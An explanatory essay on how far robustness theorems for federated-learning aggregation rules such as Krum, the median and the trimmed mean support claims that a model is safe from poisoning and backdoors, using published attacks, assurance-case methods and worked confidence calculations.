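A developer takes several steps to argue from a robustness theorem that a model is secure, and different attacks broke different steps. The table sorts the main cases by the step that failed.

| Step that failed | Attack | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A premise was false in practice | Xie and colleagues on Krum | Honest updates varied far more, relative to the gradient, than Krum's original theorem allows |
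| A premise was false in practice | Özfatura and colleagues on centred clipping | The large losses came with 20% malicious clients, but the proof covers at most 10% |
| The bound was true but too loose | Fang and colleagues on the trimmed mean | The error more than doubled, although the calculated squared deviation was about a fifteenth of what the bound allows |
| The bound covered one round, not the whole run | Baruch and colleagues on Krum | Each shift was about as large as honest noise, but it pointed the same way in every round |
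| The theorem bounded a quantity that the claim doesn't concern | Bhagoji and colleagues on the median, Zhu and colleagues on MultiKrum | The combined update stayed within the proven distance of the honest average while the model learned a backdoor |
| The server ran a different algorithm | Choudhary and colleagues on Filtering | The theorem covered whole updates, but the server split them into chunks |

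Some attacks fit more than one row. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, for example, the honest updates probably also varied too much for Krum's original theorem. The table omits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement attack because they used it against plain averaging, which has no robustness guarantee.

### Which assumptions held

The theorems' assumptions probably did not hold in all of these successful attacks, although Xie and colleagues claim that they held in theirs. For Krum, the honest updates probably varied more than the original theorem allows. The claim is right about the later bound by Allouah and colleagues, which requires only an honest majority, but a model can become useless without violating that bound.

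The same experiment can therefore undermine a different step of the argument depending on which theorem the developer cites. If a premise is in doubt, the developer can measure it or change the training so that it holds. If the bound is too loose, confirming the premises doesn't help, and the developer needs a tighter theorem or another kind of evidence. If a premise is false, the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the rule to succeed, but the rule may still work.

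### How much support a theorem gives depends on the claim

A developer could apply the same discount to every use of a robustness theorem, for example by treating each one as half as convincing as it looks. But a bound on distance supports some claims well and others not at all:

| Claim | Support from a bound on distance |
|---|---|
| Malicious clients can't move a single round's update beyond a stated limit | Strong, if the code and the number of malicious clients are as assumed |
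| Each round's update improves the model on the honest clients' data | Only while the honest updates agree closely enough |
| The finished model loses at most two percentage points of accuracy | Weak without separate evidence about this model |
| The finished model contains no backdoor | None |

The first claim is modest but useful. If the server clips updates to length B before averaging them, 10 malicious clients out of 100 can contribute at most 0.1B to a round, whatever data the honest clients hold. An operator who tests the model every 20 rounds then knows the malicious updates added at most 2B to it between tests. Plain averaging without clipping has no such limit.

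The problem with the last claim is a missing inference, so a discount is the wrong response. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) check whether an argument is logically sound before putting a number on it. This order avoids a problem that Graydon and Holloway found in other numerical methods, which can hide a fatal weakness. In one of their examples, an argument with many strong claims and one weak one still gets a high overall score.

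The same could happen here. Suppose a developer is 99% confident in each of three claims, about the code, the number of malicious clients and the proof, but only 5% confident in a fourth, that a bound on distance excludes backdoors. The average is about 76%, which looks high even though the argument doesn't work. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the developer wouldn't calculate a number, because nobody could accept the fourth claim as true.

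A certificate for individual predictions, such as the one for Cao, Jia and Gong's ensemble, supports a claim about backdoors on the inputs it covers. But a developer who uses Krum can't cite that certificate, because its theorem is about a different system.

### What a proof shows about a real system

Engineers in other fields also rely on proofs about idealised systems. They can examine arguments based on such proofs using eliminative argumentation, which means listing the reasons to doubt an argument and showing why particular doubts don't apply. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) proposed a basis for this method because engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence an assurance case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as engineers eliminate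 doubts.

Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) apply the method to proofs in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*. Their simplest example is a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the third side is 5. But nobody can build a perfect triangle, so suppose an engineer is 99% confident that each of the two sides is within 0.02 of its intended length and that the angle is within one degree of 90. Goodenough and Weinstock calculate that the engineer can then be 99% confident that the third side is within 0.05 of 5, but only 66% confident that it is within 0.02.

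The proof is equally good in both cases, but it supports the looser claim much better. An error of one degree in the angle changes the third side by about 0.04, while an error of 0.02 in either of the other sides changes it by at most 0.016. Measuring the angle more accurately would therefore do more for the tighter claim than checking the proof again. For an aggregation rule, the honest variance is often the input whose error matters most.

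Goodenough and Weinstock list general reasons to doubt a conclusion that rests on a proof. Each has a counterpart in the research on aggregation:

- The proof contains an error. Xie and colleagues' theorem about the median, for instance, lacks a condition it needs.
- The theorem's conclusion isn't equivalent to the property that the engineer claims. Closeness to the honest average doesn't amount to accuracy or to the absence of a backdoor.
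- The mathematical model doesn't match the structure of the system. For example, the server splits updates into chunks, or the data are heterogeneous when the theorem requires i.i.d. data.
- The model's parameters don't match the system, because more clients are malicious or honest updates vary more than the developer assumed.

Their second example is a proof that an unauthorised user can't start an engine. One piece of evidence in the proof's favour is that the engineers couldn't prove this for earlier versions of the mathematical model, so the proof was a check that could fail.

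A developer can also test an aggregation rule's code by running it on small inputs with known answers. For the seven numbers in the earlier example, the original Krum returns 2 and the adapted one returns 3, so this test would show which version the server runs.

### The argument with its missing steps

The attacks tested the argument that the trained model is safe from poisoning because the server uses a provably robust rule and fewer clients are malicious than the rule tolerates. The version below adds the missing steps for a rule with a bound like Allouah and colleagues', and gives the main defeater after each step. The honest spread is the square root of the honest variance, and G is the largest honest spread that the developer expects at any point in training.

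1. The server's code computes the rule that the theorem covers. *Unless* it splits the updates into chunks, as in the systems that HIDRA attacks, or implements a different version of the rule.
2. At most f of the n clients in any round are malicious. *Unless* random selection sometimes draws more, or the attacker controls more of the population than the developer thinks.
3. In every round, the combined update is within √κ times the honest spread of the honest average. This follows from the first two steps by the theorem, *unless* the proof contains an error.
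4. The honest spread never exceeds G. *Unless* the real clients are more diverse than the trusted clients in the trial from which the developer estimated G.
5. Errors of up to √κ · G, repeated in every round, leave the model's accuracy close to what it would be without an attack. *Unless* small pushes add up, as in the attacks by Baruch and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, or reverse the direction of learning, as in Xie and colleagues' attack.
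6. Errors of this size can't make the model give an attacker's chosen output on inputs that matter. *Unless* honest clients rarely hold such inputs, as in Wang and colleagues' attack, or the malicious updates look like ordinary ones, as in SPA.

If all six steps hold, the model is safe from both wrecking and backdoors. In their published form, the defeaters of steps 5 and 6 are the strongest, because researchers have demonstrated them against the rules that developers are most likely to use. Without those two steps, a weaker claim survives:

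> In every round with at most f malicious clients, the combined update is within √κ · G of the honest clients' average, whatever the malicious clients send.

This still rules out the worst weakness of plain averaging, which lets a single client set the average to any value. It doesn't rule out every form of model replacement, because a backdoored model close to the shared model can lie within the limit. To reach the original conclusion, the developer has to rely on other controls: who can become a client, what data clients can use, and how the operator tests a model before release.

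A developer won't be able to answer every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. According to the paper, engineers can defeat a defeater, reduce its effect, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the last option only for negligible risks and for minor ones that remain acceptable when added together. Their example of a minor risk is a warning from a program that checks code. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but a hundred wouldn't be.

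Rounds with too many malicious clients show how to apply this test. Suppose an attacker controls 20% of a large population of clients, and training runs for 1,000 rounds. If the server draws 50 clients per round, malicious clients will almost never make up at least half of a round, and a developer could reasonably accept that risk. If it draws ten, this would happen in about 33 rounds, and the theorem would set no limit in any of them. The developer would then have to draw more clients per round or choose a different defence.

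### Checking the bound for 100 clients

Before citing a bound, a developer should put numbers into it. The following figures are an illustration. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server uses the adapted Krum. The formula from Allouah and colleagues gives

κ = 6 · (1 + 10/80) = 6.75

The bound is on squared distance, so the error can be up to √6.75, or about 2.6, times the honest spread. If that spread is three times as long as the honest average, which stands in for the gradient here, the bound allows an error about 7.8 times as long as that average. Any error longer than the honest average can reverse it, so the bound can't rule out a step in the wrong direction.

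The bound covers the worst case for any set of updates, so a reversed step may not happen even when the bound allows it. The next table gives the same check for other rules. Its last column shows the largest honest spread, relative to the length of the honest average, at which the bound still excludes a reversed step.

| Rule | κ | Largest error, in honest spreads | Largest spread that excludes a reversed step |
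|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (adapted) | 6.75 | 2.60 | 0.38 |
| Median | 5.06 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| MultiKrum | 2.62 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Minimum for any rule | 0.125 | 0.35 | 2.83 |

If the spread is 3, none of these rules passes. Even the smallest possible κ allows an error 1.06 times as long as the honest average, so a better theorem of the same kind wouldn't help, and the developer has to change the training instead.

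If sampling noise causes all of the spread, clients can reduce it enough by averaging over more examples per update, about 61 times as many for Krum and about eight times as many for the trimmed mean. Momentum would also reduce the spread, to about 0.69 with β = 0.9, which is low enough for the trimmed mean but not for the other three rules, and to about 0.21 with β = 0.99, which is low enough for all four. The momentum figures ignore the inclusion of gradients from earlier versions of the model. Neither method removes the part of the spread that comes from lasting differences between clients' data.

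The server can't measure the honest spread, because it doesn't know which updates are honest. But it can sometimes tell that the spread is larger than the developer assumed. In Allouah and colleagues' version of Krum, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest updates, counting itself. For an honest update, this sum can't exceed the sum over the n − f honest updates. Averaged over the honest updates, the latter sum is exactly 2(n − f) times the honest variance, and the lowest score can't exceed that average. Therefore

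honest variance ≥ lowest score / (2(n − f))

With 90 honest clients, the server divides the lowest score by 180. If the result is larger than G² and at most f clients are malicious, step 4 of the argument is false in that round, whatever the malicious clients have sent. A smaller result doesn't confirm step 4, since malicious clients can lower the score by sending updates close to one another. The check requires almost no extra computation if the server already runs Krum.

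### Four steps at 90% each

Even a sound argument leaves some doubt, which can be useful to quantify. For the claim about accuracy, the uncertain steps are 1, 2, 4 and 5, assuming the theorem's proof is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is 90% confident in each. The attacks give little reason to be that confident in step 5 without good tests.

If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole argument is

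0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If the developer doesn't know how the doubts are related, the result is still at least

1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6

Confidence is lowest when only one of the four steps can be wrong at a time, because their probabilities of error then add up. Confidence would be 0.9 if the steps could only be wrong together.

Both calculations come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend either for general use. They found that the results are very low for large arguments and hardly depend on how an argument is built. But they still recommend multiplying when each step builds on the one before, provided that each number is estimated assuming the earlier steps are true. Multiplying suits this argument because the limit in step 5 comes from steps 1 to 4. The developer should therefore estimate step 5 assuming those four steps are true.

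Using the wrong formula can make an argument look far stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence values when claims cover separate parts of a risk, such as different hazards, and multiply the doubts when independent lines of evidence support the same claim. With four values of 0.9, the first method gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.9999. Neither method fits a chain in which one false step defeats the conclusion.

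Barrett and colleagues' argument about cyber attacks is also a chain of three steps. They were 48% confident in detecting a new attack, 81% in updating the safety case and 56% in taking the AI system offline. Multiplying these gives about 22%, while the more cautious method gives zero, so the choice of method can matter a great deal.

The remaining doubt can dominate the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two with

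R = P · R(argument correct) + (1 − P) · R(argument wrong)

where P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success if the argument is correct and a 30% chance if it is wrong. With P = 0.66, the overall chance is about 11%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Quoting only the 1% would be badly misleading.

A simpler alternative is to count defeaters. Diemert, Shortt and Weber describe this method in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), where 5|6 means that engineers have resolved five of six defeaters. But a developer who had resolved the defeaters for the first five steps would write 5|6 even though the argument did not cover backdoors. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Diemert and colleagues also found practitioners sceptical that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number". A number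 is probably most useful for comparing improvements. Raising one step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the product only from 0.66 to 0.72, so the developer would have to work on several steps.

### When an attack test counts as evidence

Because the theorems leave steps 5 and 6 open, a developer has to support them mainly with experiments, usually by attacking a copy of the system. Passing a test is good evidence only if an insecure system would probably have failed it. Bloomfield and Rushby measure this with the logarithm of

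P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose a secure system passes a test 98% of the time, and a developer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be secure or insecure. If an insecure system would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence that the system is secure only from 50% to 52%. If an insecure system would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises it to 83%.

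These numbers are invented too, but tests with reversed labels were about as uninformative as the first case. In Fang and colleagues' main experiment, Krum's error was 0.13 with reversed labels and 0.80 under an attack designed for Krum. To be strong evidence, a test should meet the following conditions:

1. The attacker knows the rule, its settings and the honest updates, and adapts the attack to them. FLAME stopped the older backdoors in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but SPA succeeded against it almost every time.
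2. The attack pursues the outcome that the claim excludes. A test of accuracy is no evidence about backdoors.
3. The test uses the server's own code, with realistic data and the planned numbers of clients and local training steps. In three different set-ups, Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean reduced accuracy on MNIST by anything from 1.7 to 21.3 points.
4. The test runs as long as real training and measures the version of the model that the operator would release. The best accuracy during a run can hide a later collapse.
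5. The attack works against a system that ought to fail, such as a server with plain averaging. Otherwise a pass may only show that the attack was weak.
6. The developer repeats every test and reports the worst result across attacks, together with the result without an attack. For a backdoor, this includes trying the attacker's inputs on a model trained without the attacker, to separate planted errors from ordinary ones.

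*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that automates part of this work. For the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, the library can test a range of strengths in each round against the server's rule and the current honest updates, then use the one that moves the combined update furthest from the honest average. After running all the attacks the user has chosen, it reports the accuracy under the most harmful one.

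This is much better than testing with fixed attacks, but it doesn't meet every condition. The software searches for the largest distance, and Fang and colleagues found that an attack that maximised distance did no damage under the trimmed mean or the median, while one that also accounted for direction did. For each attack, the software records the model's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. None of the attacks that González and colleagues name plants a backdoor, so a developer would have to add some to test step 6.

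A wide choice of attacks matters because a rule can do well against one and badly against another. The heterogeneous MNIST tests by Allouah and colleagues, with 4 of 17 clients malicious, gave these accuracies for two rules without mixing:

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues, tuned | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| Xie and colleagues, tuned | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Reversed labels | 36.9% | 93.9% |
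| Reversed gradients | 27.5% | 57.9% |
| Copying an honest client | 89.8% | 96.9% |

Reversed gradients, one of the simplest attacks, did the most damage for both rules, so a developer shouldn't drop simple attacks from a test because more sophisticated ones exist. The test also needs more than one run per attack, because results can vary widely between runs. When the server averaged updates in random groups and then took the median, accuracy under the tuned version of Xie and colleagues' attack was 42.8%, plus or minus 21.3 points, over five runs.

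### Objections to discounting

Newer robust aggregation rules partly address the old attacks. Where a new theorem removes a defeater, the developer should also remove the discount for it. For example, momentum addresses the concern that small pushes leave a permanent error, as long as the system meets the conditions of the newer theorems.

However, some improvements appear only in experiments. With 10 of 100 clients malicious, nearest-neighbour mixing raises the proven κ for Krum from 6.75 to about 6.9, so the result of the numerical check is slightly worse. But in the MNIST tests, mixing raised Krum's lowest accuracy from 10% to 70%. This is evidence for step 5, but it comes from five attacks and one set-up, so the developer should treat it as a test result, not as part of the guarantee.

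The published attacks are also a selected sample. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works, and they often choose conditions in which it works well. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, complained about the large attacker fractions in earlier tests. A developer therefore can't use the share of papers that report a successful attack to estimate how likely an attack on a real system is to succeed. But one counterexample is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, so the attacks are good evidence that steps 5 and 6 need support. They are poor evidence about whether confidence in those steps should be 0.9 or 0.5. Test results for defences are also selected, since the designers usually choose which attacks to test against.

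A developer may also count the same doubt twice. Suppose the developer lowers confidence in both step 4 and step 5 because honest updates may vary more than expected. If that is the only doubt about step 5, the four steps contain three separate doubts, and confidence should be 0.9³, or about 0.73, instead of 0.66. A developer makes the same mistake by discounting a guarantee because attacks on aggregation rules exist, and again for each specific attack. To avoid this, the developer can assign each doubt to a single step and estimate confidence in later steps assuming the earlier ones hold. Good attack tests can also replace part of the discount, because they measure the damage directly and don't depend on how loose the bound is.

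The opposite mistake is to treat evidence as independent when it isn't. If a theorem and an attack test each support a claim with 80% confidence, multiplying the two 20% doubts leaves 4% doubt, or 96% confidence. But if both depend on the same trial with trusted clients, an unrepresentative trial would undermine both. In the extreme case, where the test adds nothing to the theorem, confidence remains at 80%.

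A developer might also argue that a rule doesn't need a strong guarantee as long as it is better than plain averaging. Bloomfield and Rushby allow claims of this kind and give the example "the new system will be no less reliable than the old". Such a claim is easier to support than a claim of security, but it isn't always true. Krum did worse than plain averaging under Baruch and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, and in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests on the same dataset it lowered accuracy by about 40 points even without an attacker. However, Krum is clearly better than plain averaging against one client that sends an enormous update.

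A comparison between a robust aggregation rule and plain averaging has to state which attacks it covers and how much accuracy the rule loses when nobody attacks. Plain averaging is also too weak a baseline, because norm clipping removes its worst weakness with few drawbacks. A developer who wants to show that Krum is worth using should compare it with norm clipping as well.
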